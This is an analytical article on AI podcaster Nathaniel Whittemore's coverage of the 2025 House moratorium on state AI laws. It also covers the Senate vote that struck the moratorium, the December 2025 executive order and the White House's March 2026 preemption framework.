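# Nathaniel Whittemore on the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws

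## Whittemore's programme and the House proposal of May 2025

Nathaniel Whittemore, who goes by the initials NLW, hosts The AI Daily Brief, a podcast and video programme on artificial intelligence. He also runs Superintelligent, a company that advises businesses on adopting AI. He has covered on the programme a long dispute over who should regulate AI in the United States. Congress has passed no general AI law, and state legislatures have been writing their own. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing those laws for ten years. The Senate removed this moratorium from the bill in July, and the White House and some members of Congress have since looked for other ways to override the states.

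### The programme

According to AI Engineer's conference biography, *Nathaniel Whittemore (NLW)*, Whittemore studied history at Northwestern University, edited a publication on social entrepreneurship for Change.org, worked at an education investment firm and then hosted The Breakdown, a daily podcast on cryptocurrency and macroeconomics. In 2023 he turned to AI and founded Superintelligent, which first sold practical lessons in using AI. The company now uses voice agents to interview a client's employees, looks for bottlenecks in their work and ranks the places where AI might help.

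Whittemore describes *The AI Daily Brief (Formerly The AI Breakdown)* as covering topics that range from creative tools to disruption at work to the risk that advanced AI poses to human survival. The programme covers law and policy when they are in the news.

An episode of The AI Daily Brief usually has two parts, a run of headlines and then one main story. *The Coming AI Rules Battle* (2026), from 23 March, is typical. Whittemore opened with OpenAI's hiring plans, staff training at FedEx, possible job cuts at HSBC and new AI agents at Meta. After the advertisements, he spent the rest of the 27-minute episode on the politics of AI rules and the White House's proposals for a national AI law. He went through the proposals point by point and read out or quoted nine people's reactions to them or to a rival Senate bill, occasionally adding a sentence or two of his own. This fits his account of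 how he gathers material in Every's *How a Top Podcaster Rides the AI Wave* (2024), where he said he works from bookmarked posts on X, Google News, a news aggregator and an AI search tool.

The format makes it easy to credit Whittemore with other people's opinions. In the March episode he quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, as saying that Senator Marsha Blackburn's 291-page AI bill would make "European technocrats blush with envy". Whittemore introduced the line as summing up "the response of many" and moved on without endorsing it. A few minutes later he read a critical statement on the White House proposals by Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, and then gave his own view that the statement's language "leaves a lot more space for collaboration than it might seem at first".

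Third-party summaries make it harder to separate Whittemore's views from those he reads aloud. One published alongside the transcript lists, as an insight of the episode, that the White House meant its document as an opening bid in a negotiation. That point came from a post by Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, which Whittemore had read aloud. Whittemore took it up more mildly, closing "in that spirit" with the thought that a much bigger conversation was beginning. A post he reads is therefore evidence of what he thought worth airing, and of his own opinion only where he adds his agreement.

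Whittemore's audience seems to be largely businesspeople, judging by titles he published around the time of the House vote, such as "Why Your Company Needs to Move Faster on AI", "16 Ways Enterprise AI is Changing" and "How to Make AI Work at Work". In May 2025, he thanked four sponsors in *The Age of AI Diplomacy*: the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, the software company Blitzy, the consultancy Vertice Labs and his own Superintelligent. By August 2026, according to StationLM's *Nathaniel Whittemore*, he was also co-hosting a podcast for KPMG. None of this shows why he holds any particular view.

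While the moratorium was before Congress, it was not a main topic of the programme either. Episode titles and short descriptions from 23 May to 29 June 2025 covered new Claude models, entry-level jobs, coding agents and Apple's troubles with AI, but none mentioned the moratorium. The descriptions often leave out the headlines, though, so Whittemore may well have reported on it there.

### Preemption, and why the ban sat in a budget bill

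Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, under which federal law prevails over state law. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, explain that it can happen because the two laws conflict or because Congress means to occupy a whole field of regulation. Congress can also write the displacement into the statute, which lawyers call express preemption, and they put the moratorium under that heading. (Both writers favour a moratorium, and Thierer is the man whose post Whittemore read out the following March.)

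Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, called the plan "NOT federal preemption" and almost certainly unlawful (Goodman 2025, *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Overbroad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional*). Hung (2026) develops the constitutional objection more fully in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*. Ordinary preemption removes state rules that conflict with a federal one, whereas the moratorium would have suspended state rules whether or not they conflicted with anything. Hung thinks this raises a problem under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. The provision never became law, so no court had to decide the question.

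Supporters attached the moratorium to the One Big Beautiful Bill, the tax and spending bill that carried much of President Trump's agenda, because that bill could pass the Senate through budget reconciliation. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, but reconciliation allows legislation on spending, revenue and the debt limit to pass by simple majority. The Byrd rule keeps out provisions that have no effect on the budget, or only an incidental one, unless 60 senators vote to waive it. A ban on enforcing state AI laws does not look much like a budget measure. "I don't know whether it will pass the Byrd Rule," Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, said in a report by Fortune (2025).

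The drafters put the ban in the same section as a $500 million appropriation for AI in federal computer systems. According to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025), Republicans could therefore argue that the money would not achieve its purpose unless Congress also held back state regulation.

Republican staff on the House Energy and Commerce Committee published the first version of the proposal on Sunday 11 May. The committee approved its part of the bill on 14 May, and the full House passed the whole package on 22 May. The first version, as quoted in *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, covered any state law "regulating" AI. The version that passed the House covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI, and only AI that had entered interstate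 commerce. Companies sell most commercial AI across state lines, so this condition would have excluded little of it. Some later commentary, including Hung's article, quotes the earlier wording.

### What section 43201(c) barred

The ban is one sentence in section 43201(c) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1*. For ten years from the bill's enactment, no state, city or county could enforce its own laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems.

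Because the section used the verb "enforce", states could still have passed AI laws and kept old ones on the books, but officials could not have acted on them. Frazier and Thierer describe the ban as stopping states from "making or enforcing" such rules, which goes further than the text. If the section had still been in the bill when Trump signed it on 4 July 2025, the ban would have lasted until July 2035.

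The section gave no federal agency the job of enforcing it against the states, so that work would probably have fallen to companies. Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary on a later Senate draft, that anyone could likely sue to stop a state from enforcing an AI rule against them.

The definitions are broad. An AI model is a software component that uses AI techniques to turn a defined set of inputs into outputs. An AI system is any "data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that runs even partly on AI, which could include a phone or a car. An automated decision system is any computation based on machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation which materially influences or replaces a human decision. It need not use AI, so a credit score from an ordinary statistical model would count if a bank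 relied on it when deciding whether to lend.

The exceptions take up more of the bill than the ban does:

1. States could enforce a law whose primary purpose and effect was to clear legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline procedures such as licensing, zoning and procurement so that people could adopt it more easily.
2. They could enforce a law that placed no substantive requirement on AI, meaning requirements on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability, taxes and the like. A requirement was acceptable if federal law imposed it, or if it came from a generally applicable law that treated comparable non-AI systems in the same way.
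3. They could charge a fee or demand a bond if it was reasonable, reflected costs and fell equally on comparable non-AI systems.
4. They could enforce any provision to the extent that breaking it carried a criminal penalty.

Frazier and Thierer treat the first three tests as separate exceptions, splitting the first in two, and leave the fourth off their list. But the bill joins the first three with "and", and puts "or" only before the fourth. Read literally, it would have required a law to pass all three tests at once, so a general consumer protection statute would have qualified only if its main purpose was to promote AI. Hardly any general law has that purpose, so the passage about generally applicable laws would have had almost no effect, which is a good reason for a court to prefer the looser reading. A state could also have argued that a general law does not "regulate" AI and so needs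 no exception. Frazier and Thierer note that the bill left "regulate" undefined, and that courts often read federal statutes narrowly when it is unclear whether Congress meant to displace state law. They add that legal experts dispute whether this presumption applies to express preemption.

The criminal exception is odd in a different way, because it would have left the harsher kind of regulation in place. A state could no longer have collected a civil fine for breaking an AI rule, but it could have kept enforcing a law that made the same conduct a crime.

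### The text applied to Colorado and California

Colorado enacted its AI Act, Senate Bill 205, in May 2024. The act requires risk assessments and transparency for high-risk uses of AI in areas such as employment, healthcare and housing, according to Gundani (2025), in *AI Regulation and Federalism*. The law firm summary McDermott Will & Emery's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025) adds guardrails against discrimination and gives 2026 as the year the duties would take effect. (Colorado has since overhauled the act, as Forrest and Caravello (2026) discuss in *AI Policy Update*, so what follows concerns the 2025 version.)

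Suppose an employer in Denver uses a program that scores job applications, and its managers interview only the top scorers. Under the House bill, the program is an automated decision system. The duties to assess its risks and disclose its use are documentation requirements, and the guardrails concern its design or performance. Colorado's act exists to protect applicants, not to speed adoption, so the duties do not qualify for the first exception. They do not qualify for the second because they come from state law and apply only to AI; an employer who sorts applications by hand has no such duties. The exception for fees does not apply. Unless a breach carried a criminal penalty, Colorado could not have enforced the duties. MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* reaches the same result for the act as a whole.

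A rejected applicant could still have relied on ordinary discrimination law, at least on the looser reading of the exceptions. An employer who turns people away because of their race is liable whether a manager or a program did the sorting. Frazier and Thierer list other general laws that would have continued to apply to AI, including the law on unfair and deceptive practices, product defect law and common law remedies. But the applicant would have lost the employer's duty to look for bias before it did harm, and the disclosure that software was involved. The loss of disclosure matters because people who don't know that a program scored them have little reason to suspect it and sue.

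California's AB 2013 is an easier case. It requires developers to disclose information about the data they used to train their AI. The moratorium would have suspended it because it is a documentation duty specific to AI that no federal law imposes. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 would have remained in force because it is a general law that applies whatever technology a business uses. It gives people rights to see and delete the personal data that businesses hold on them, and to opt out of some uses. Californians could still have asked an AI company for their own records, but the state could not have made the company describe its training data to the public.

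According to IAPP's *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*, states would have lost the rules on automated decision-making in their comprehensive privacy statutes but kept the rest, if courts could separate the two. The effect on biometric data laws, such as Illinois's, was less clear. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, told The Markup that one of the exceptions could reasonably be read to protect state privacy law, but warned that "we can't count on" the courts agreeing.

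Frazier and Thierer advised states to write laws that the ban would not cover. They suggested that, instead of passing a law on AI discrimination in lending, a state could strengthen its discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems used in lending". But the moratorium covered automated decision systems as well as AI. To fit the exception for general laws, a rule had to apply in the same way to comparable systems that were neither AI nor automated decision systems, and a rule written only for automated systems does not do that. If two supporters of the moratorium could suggest a law that it appears to forbid, state legislators would have had trouble complying with it too.

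### No federal rules in their place

The House bill set no federal standards, such as for risk assessments or training data, to replace the state laws it would have barred. Apart from the ban and its definitions, section 43201 contains only the $500 million for the Commerce Department to spend by September 2034 on replacing old business systems, adopting AI and improving cybersecurity. Existing federal law would have continued to apply to AI, and Congress could have legislated later, but the ten-year ban would have run whether or not it did.

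Frazier and Thierer answer with precedents from the early internet. In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress barred state and local rules that kept companies out of the telecoms market, and in 1998 it barred discriminatory state taxes on electronic commerce. They point out that Congress did not write a new regime to replace what it had removed in either case. The precedents show that Congress can preempt state rules without substituting its own, but they are a weaker guide to what would have followed the moratorium. The 1998 law dealt with one kind of tax, and telecoms already had a federal regulator, the Federal Communications Commission. The moratorium covered hiring, lending, housing, medicine and anything else in which a program produces a score, and AI as such had no federal regulator. The Senate's later draft cut the term to five years and rewrote the exceptions, but it kept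 the basic design of a ban on enforcing state rules.

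## The Senate vote of July 2025 and the argument over differing state laws

Some Republicans had doubts about the moratorium well before it reached the Senate floor. Vice President JD Vance said he "can go both ways" on it and did not expect it to make the final bill, according to IAPP's *Further doubt cast over viability of proposed US state-level AI law moratorium*. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee that drafted the moratorium, conceded that House members "didn't socialize" the idea within the party. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill in May, said in June that she had not known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no if she had.

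### A ban becomes a condition on broadband money

In the Senate, the moratorium first had to get past the Byrd rule. Before a reconciliation bill reaches the floor, staff from both parties argue over provisions that might break the rule in front of the parliamentarian, a non-partisan official who advises on procedure. If she found that the ban broke the rule, the Republicans, with 53 seats, could not waive the rule on their own.

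The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #58* describes how Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, got round this by attaching the ban to a grant. Under his draft, a state that wanted money from the federal broadband programme would have to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years. Congress had set aside $42.45 billion for the programme in 2021 to build networks in places with poor service. The provision now affected who received federal funds, so Cruz could defend it as a budget measure.

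The new design also weakened the Tenth Amendment objection to the House text. Congress can generally attach conditions to money it offers, because a state can refuse it. But in 2012 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not threaten states' existing Medicaid funds to make them expand that programme, and a threat to broadband money that states were already counting on would have been open to the same objection.

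Cruz narrowed the moratorium to satisfy the Byrd rule, and the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, accepted the new version. It put only $500 million of new money at stake and left the earlier $42.45 billion alone. Divided evenly among the fifty states, that is $10 million each, compared with roughly $850 million each from the older fund. According to the same newsletter, the change "significantly weakened the moratorium", since a state might have preferred to give up the new money and keep its AI laws. California and New York, whose bills worried AI companies most, could probably have afforded to do that.

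### The deal between Cruz and Blackburn

On Saturday 28 June the Senate voted 51 to 49 to begin debate on the whole bill. That led to a "vote-a-rama", a long session in which senators propose and vote on amendments in quick succession. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, were expected to propose an amendment deleting the moratorium.

Cruz tried to prevent this by negotiating with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had criticised the ban. She wanted to keep her state's 2024 law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. They agreed on a text that cut the ban's term to five years. According to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter July 2 2025* (2025), the ban would have applied to states that took any part of the $500 million. The text exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness,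 along with some laws of general application.

The exemptions covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Cantwell argued that this condition would give technology companies a new defence against state regulation and lawsuits. A state law on chatbots for children puts all of its burden on AI, so a company could have called the burden disproportionate and asked a court to block the law.

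Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday 30 June. In a statement quoted by FGS Global, she said that without a federal privacy framework, the provision could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". By the end of the day she was a lead sponsor of an amendment to strike the moratorium.

### What 99 votes to 1 meant

The Senate voted on the amendment at about 4:30 on the morning of Tuesday 1 July. EPIC, a privacy group that had opposed the ban, names the sponsors as Blackburn, Cantwell and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, in *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). The amendment passed 99 to 1, with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, casting the only vote against. Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025) reports that the Senate passed the rest of the bill later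 that day, with Vance breaking a tie.

The 99 votes to delete the moratorium don't show how many senators opposed preemption, since even Cruz, who had written the provision, voted to delete it. The amendment needed only a simple majority, so if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus backed it, four Republicans were enough to pass it. Blackburn, Collins and Hawley supported it, and other Republicans had voiced doubts about the moratorium. A senator who favored the moratorium could have voted no, but would still have lost and would have been on record against a measure that its sponsors presented as protecting children.

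Blackburn left the deal because she did not want to block state AI laws before Congress had passed its own privacy rules. She might have accepted a bill that did both. Other senators could have objected to the ten-year term or to settling the matter in a tax bill. The roll call does not show which senators voted for reasons like these and which believed that states should always be free to regulate AI.

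Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strike AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported the moratorium, and that it was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies. The vote shows that their support was not enough to make senators publicly defend this particular text once the deal had collapsed.

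### Whittemore's episodes from May to July 2025

The episode listings of The AI Daily Brief for these months do not show what position, if any, Whittemore took on the moratorium or the patchwork argument. If he commented in July, he most likely did so in the July 24 episode, "America's AI Action Plan". The plan, published by the White House the day before, told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some AI funding. The episode's title does not show whether he discussed that passage.

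In December 2025, NLW wrote in *The AI Daily Brief Newsletter is Back* that politics has to be "pretty punchy" to make the main episode, because most of his listeners are "practical and business-minded" and want to know what will affect their work. By then, a change in chip policy and the coming executive order on state AI laws had met that standard. This is a plausible reason why the moratorium is absent from his titles, though he did not apply it to the July vote himself. Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2025) devoted the first episode of *Scaling Laws*, a podcast with a different audience, to the moratorium's defeat the day after it happened, with Adam Thierer as one of the guests.

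### The patchwork argument

Supporters of the moratorium relied heavily on the argument against a patchwork of state laws. *Who Regulates AI*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues that differing state laws could break up the national market and burden startups with compliance costs that make it harder for them to keep up with larger companies. The firm invests in AI startups, so it has a stake in the outcome.

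Hiring software shows how the costs arise. New York City requires an independent bias audit before an employer uses certain automated tools to screen candidates. A 2024 Illinois law makes employers give notice when they use AI in employment decisions. Colorado's AI Act, as it stood in 2025, called for risk assessments. These duties fall largely on employers, but employers will ask their software vendors for the paperwork. A ten-person vendor with customers in all three places has to study three laws, with three definitions of the software they cover, and prepare documents for each. Microsoft would have to do much the same work, but could spread the cost over far more sales. The small vendor could instead build its product to the strictest rule everywhere, which would let one state set the standard for the country, or stop selling in some places.

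a16z also points out that states introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. As a count of bills this is sound. MultiState's *Congress' Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* (2025) was tracking 1,009 of them, across all 50 states, while the moratorium was moving through the House. But a bill imposes no duties until it becomes law, and most bills never do. Connecticut's SB 2 is an example. Its state Senate passed it only after stripping out many of the duties to document AI systems and reduce the risk of discrimination, and it then died in the state's House. It still counts towards the thousand.

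The number of laws was far smaller. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025) put it at more than 150 in July, accumulated over several years. Even that overstates how many laws any one company faces. MultiState's news from the same week included a new South Carolina law on sexual deepfakes and New York rules for AI companions, neither of which matters to a company selling hiring software. A better measure of the patchwork would count the duties that apply to the same product and differ from state to state. Colorado's act alone might add more to that count than fifty laws about deepfakes.

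Companies could still face real costs, since they pay lawyers to track bills that fail, and 150 laws leave plenty of room for conflicting definitions. Kak and Myers-West, who run the AI Now Institute, replied that the industry's patchwork claim was "not grounded in fact" and that states were writing targeted rules that are easy to administer. That may be true of each rule, but it does not show that a company can easily comply with a dozen of them at once.

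### National rules or no rules

Another a16z complaint is that many state laws would impose "paperwork-heavy compliance regimes" on how companies build models instead of targeting harmful uses. This objection is to the laws' content and would apply even if all fifty states had passed the same law. A single federal law with the same requirements would produce much of the same paperwork.

If the problem is that state laws differ, the obvious remedy is a common standard, which the moratorium did not contain. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who signed Colorado's AI Act, called for "a national regulatory framework for AI to preempt the states" and avoid a patchwork, in a clip played on WNYC's *Trump's Effort to Ban State AI Laws*. The patchwork argument therefore has supporters in both parties, but it is a much better argument for replacing state rules than for suspending them for ten years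 with nothing in their place.

Andrew Ng (2025), a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, made a separate case for a pause in *How The U.S. "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shape AI Regulation*. He was disappointed that the final bill left out the moratorium. He argued that state-by-state rules would hamper innovation and bring smaller benefits, and that lawmakers are most likely to pass bad rules while a technology is new and poorly understood. He thought that companies can exaggerate the dangers of AI at that stage and use the alarm to win laws that hold back their competitors, especially developers of open-source models. In his view, a moratorium would have given regulators time to learn which risks were realistic.

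One of Ng's examples was SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. He thought it held developers responsible for misuse they could not prevent. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, which weakens Ng's example because California stopped the bill without help from Congress.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also cited the newness of the technology, but he opposed the moratorium. In a New York Times article quoted in Jawbreaker's *The Race Against the AI Clock*, he called a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" because AI was advancing so quickly. He thought it could change the world fundamentally within two years, and that in ten years "all bets are off". Without a federal plan, he argued, a moratorium would leave the states unable to act and the country with no national policy to fall back on.

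Amodei wanted a federal rule requiring the leading developers to disclose how they test their models and reduce serious risks, and he accepted that such a rule could then override the patchwork of state laws. Ng's suspicion about motives has some basis here, since Anthropic already published much of this information and would have found the rule easy to follow. But Amodei's point about time is good whatever his company stood to gain. If the purpose of a pause is to let lawmakers learn, they need to be able to act on what they learn. Under the House text, a state that discovered a serious danger in 2027 would have had to wait until 2035 or persuade Congress to change the law.

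### Who would have gained, and who would have lost protection

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders rejected the complaint about compliance in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, an essay of December 2025. They pointed out that makers of cars, toys and food already cope with local rules. The AI industry includes some of the world's most valuable companies, and it complies with European rules that are more burdensome than any the states had adopted.

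This is a strong answer to Microsoft and Meta, which had more to gain from the moratorium than their allies' talk of startups suggested. It is less convincing for a ten-person company, but a legislature can exempt small companies without suspending the law for everyone else. Colorado's act, for instance, excused some employers with fewer than fifty staff from several duties.

Forty state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress in May to drop the moratorium. In a letter quoted in AZ AI Agenda's *Big Beautiful Blockage*, they called it "irresponsible" to bar all state action while Congress failed to act. They were concerned about laws against explicit deepfakes, protections for tenants when landlords use algorithms to set rents, and requirements that companies tell customers when they are dealing with an AI. Attorneys general enforce such laws, so they were defending their own powers.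 Still, companies would have received most of the savings from a moratorium, while tenants, patients and job applicants would have borne the risk that no federal protection arrived.

After the vote, states kept their power to regulate AI, and their legislatures kept writing AI laws. Lima-Strong (2025) wrote in *How US States Are Shaping AI Policy Amid Federal Debate* that the Senate's decision allowed for "more significant state-level AI policymaking".

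## Later attempts to override state laws, November 2025 to December 2026

Supporters of preemption lost the Senate vote 99 to 1, but within five months they tried again, this time with the annual defence authorisation bill. Congress passes one every year, so a provision in it has a good chance of becoming law. The Byrd rule also does not apply to it, but the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so at least seven members of the Democratic caucus would have had to vote for it.

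In November 2025, President Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, in a post quoted by Jung (2026) in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren, Democratic senators from Massachusetts, urged their colleagues to resist the attempt to override state laws, in a press release listed in FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025) of 25 November. Republicans were divided over it. Weigel described hostility to the industry in both parties in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (2025). Congress again failed to pass a moratorium, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025).

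A draft executive order against state AI laws had leaked on 20 November, while the attempt in Congress was still under way. FGS Global reported that the White House had paused it. Trump signed the final version on 11 December.

### What the December 2025 order could do

An executive order directs federal officials and cannot by itself override a state law. Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2025) explains that only Congress can pass laws that preempt state ones. The December 2025 order therefore directed federal agencies to use their existing powers against the states.

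The executive order directed the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* lists the grounds as violation of the Commerce Clause, preemption by existing federal law, or some other legal theory. The Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have inferred from it that a state may not discriminate against that trade or burden it excessively, even where Congress has passed no law. LawAI, a legal research institute, gives the example of a state that put burdensome requirements on outside developers and exempted its own. Such a law would probably be unconstitutional. Otherwise, LawAI thought a federal court was unlikely to substitute its own policy judgments for a state's.

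The order also gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a review identifying "onerous" state laws and which of them to refer to the task force. Being listed does not make a law invalid, but it could cost the state money. States with onerous laws became ineligible for the part of the federal broadband fund meant for purposes other than building networks, and other agencies were to consider conditions on their own grants. Cruz had tried to use the same broadband programme in June 2025, but he wanted Congress to write the condition into a statute. The Commerce Department would have to rely on existing law for its authority, and a state that lost money could challenge that authority in court.

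The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's AI Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Colorado replaced the act before any court ruled, and Governor Polis signed the new version on 14 May 2026. It relies on giving people notice, and EPIC complained that it drops "many important safety and testing requirements". The administration got much of what it wanted in Colorado without winning a case. But the suits may not have been decisive, since Colorado had amended the act before and Polis had already called for a national law to replace it.

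ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that other states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a policy statement that treats a law like Colorado's as preempted where it conflicts with "a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

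In his December 2025 newsletter, Whittemore treated the coming order as news for his main segment but did not indicate whether he approved of it.

### The polling in the March 2026 episode

The order also directed the president's advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. According to Neil Chilson's *Raising the Cost of Bad AI Laws*, the draft had to spare four categories of state law, including child safety protections. The lawyer Charlie Bullock told Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) that the White House framework of 20 March 2026 grew out of that instruction. On 23 March, Whittemore made the framework the main story of "The Coming AI Rules Battle".

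Whittemore started with public opinion. David Shor, head of data science at the polling firm Blue Rose Research, had recently discussed the politics of AI on the podcast Odd Lots. In the firm's polling, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues by importance, far behind the cost of living and healthcare, but it was rising faster than any other. Whittemore told listeners that AI already ranked above climate change, abortion and guns. His AI Daily Brief newsletter claims only that AI was ahead of them in its "rate of ascent". Both claims could be true, since ten issues ranked below AI.

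He then turned to jobs. Among those polled, 61% thought life had become less affordable in the past year, 77% worried that AI would eliminate entire industries and 79% worried about job openings for young people. Whittemore also reported that over half feared that they or a relative would lose a job within a year, and that a larger share, 56%, feared this would happen because of AI. This is odd, because anyone who fears losing a job to AI also fears losing a job. Perhaps the questions differed in other ways, or the mention of AI reminded people of a threat they hadn't considered.

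Whittemore did not mention that, but he did warn about the wording of another question, which asked people to choose the government's top priority in managing AI. One option was to fund new jobs and basic benefits such as healthcare, even if that limited the profits of American technology companies. The other was to keep innovating so that America outcompeted the rest of the world. The first option won easily, and Whittemore said the phrasing was "extremely likely to get this sort of response". He did not explain why, but only the first option offers people a personal benefit, and it does so at someone else's expense.

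He thought the result still mattered because Trump voters also preferred the first option, by two to one, so the division was not simply between left and right. But the question's slanted wording could have affected Trump voters' answers too. On a more evenly worded question, every group preferred creating good jobs to paying people an income, by about three to one. That result better supports his conclusion that voters care a lot about whether good jobs will continue to exist.

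None of the poll questions he cited were about who should regulate AI. The polling helps explain why politicians wanted to be seen acting on AI in an election year, but it is not evidence that voters prefer federal rules to state ones.

### State laws in the episode

Whittemore told listeners that the White House had focused much of its attention on preempting state rules, and that AI companies were taking more interest in legislation in New York and California. According to the newsletter, California had enacted SB 53 in September 2025, which protects whistleblowers and requires incident reporting. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, which has similar reporting duties, million-dollar penalties and a new oversight office. OpenAI and Google, according to the same newsletter, had publicly described these states' laws as "manageable" or "emerging" models to align around if no federal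 framework arrived. Whittemore also mentioned Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress, whose sponsorship of AI bills had made him a target for political funds that oppose strict rules.

If large developers can cope with the California and New York laws, the patchwork argument is somewhat weaker, at least for safety rules on the biggest models. Whittemore did not address this, and the word "patchwork" does not appear in the episode's transcript or the newsletter. He also did not mention the 2025 vote, although he mentioned both Blackburn and Cruz.

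Whittemore criticised one state measure, a New York bill on chatbots that give legal or medical advice. He said it was meant to let consumers sue over bad advice, but predicted that in practice chatbots would give legal advice only to lawyers and medical advice only to doctors. He pointed out that many of the good stories about AI involve people who understand their medical bills or diagnoses for the first time. He concluded that "an overly heavy-handed version of this bill could be extremely damaging."

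This is a strong objection if companies respond to the risk of lawsuits by refusing all medical and legal questions, but that depends on how the bill defines advice. The Reuters headline that his newsletter links to describes a narrower rule, against chatbots "posing as lawyers", and a chatbot can explain a hospital bill without claiming to be a doctor or lawyer. His complaint was about what the bill would do, so it would apply equally to a federal law with the same terms and does not commit him to supporting preemption.

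The newsletter adds that the free speech section of the White House framework "would effectively prohibit" the New York bill, which looks doubtful. As The AI Daily Brief presented it, the section would stop the federal government from coercing technology companies over content and give Americans a remedy when federal agencies try to censor AI platforms. Neither measure restrains a state legislature. The framework's preemption proposals would be a more likely obstacle to the bill.

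### Whittemore's reading of the White House framework

Whittemore went through the framework's six headline points in order. He found parts relatively uncontroversial, such as AI companies' pledge to cover their data centres' power costs and a federal protection against unauthorised AI copies of a person's voice or likeness. Copyright was more delicate. The White House maintained that training AI on copyrighted works is lawful but wanted the courts to settle the question. It also suggested that Congress consider letting rights holders bargain collectively with AI companies without breaking antitrust law.

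Preemption was the framework's seventh point, and the White House's announcement did not mention it. Whittemore called it "the longest and most fully articulated of any of the seven points". He then moved on to the reactions without explaining which state laws Congress should override and which it should leave alone, a large omission for an episode about who will write the rules. The framework's stated goal was a "minimally burdensome national standard", a phrase the White House had already used in the December 2025 order.

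He spent longer on the recommendation that Congress create no new rulemaking body for AI. Existing regulators would oversee AI in their own fields, alongside industry-led standards, so a banking regulator would handle AI in lending. Whittemore called this one of the more interesting proposals. He explained the reasoning that AI will affect everything, so a new "mega-agency" would have to work with every other regulator, and it is simpler to let those regulators build their own expertise. He sounded sympathetic but did not endorse the idea. The approach suits lending or medicine better than it suits a general-purpose model that escapes from its developer's test environment, because no existing regulator is clearly responsible for that problem.

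Whittemore gave his own opinion most plainly on worker training. He was "very glad" that the framework included an AI-ready workforce, but said the White House had "absolutely no idea what this actually is going to mean in practice". He dismissed the section as a few "hand-wavy bullet points", such as adding AI training to existing education programmes and apprenticeships. He wanted a mass retraining effort nationwide. Training is close to the business of his company, Superintelligent, but his criticism also follows from the polling he had just presented. If voters care most about good jobs, a vague plan for workers is a political weakness as well as a practical one.

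### Gottheimer and the Republican right

Whittemore saw room for a deal in Josh Gottheimer's criticism because Gottheimer wrote that the framework "still has a long way to go", which Whittemore considered very different from rejecting it outright. Whittemore's reading has better support elsewhere in the same statement, where Gottheimer wrote that preemption "only makes sense" if federal law replaces what the states have built with a truly comprehensive standard. Gottheimer thus accepted that such a law could override the states. But his condition was hard for the White House to accept, because he ruled out voluntary standards and the White House wanted as few burdens as possible.

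Whittemore argued that, in some ways, the White House faced its biggest political challenges from its "right flank". His main example was Joe Allen, whom Steve Bannon's War Room account quoted as calling the AI companies' project "profoundly anti-human". Whittemore acknowledged that this view might be at the far end of opinion and that it was unclear where the right would settle. The newsletter is more tentative, saying that the biggest challenge "may not be from the left".

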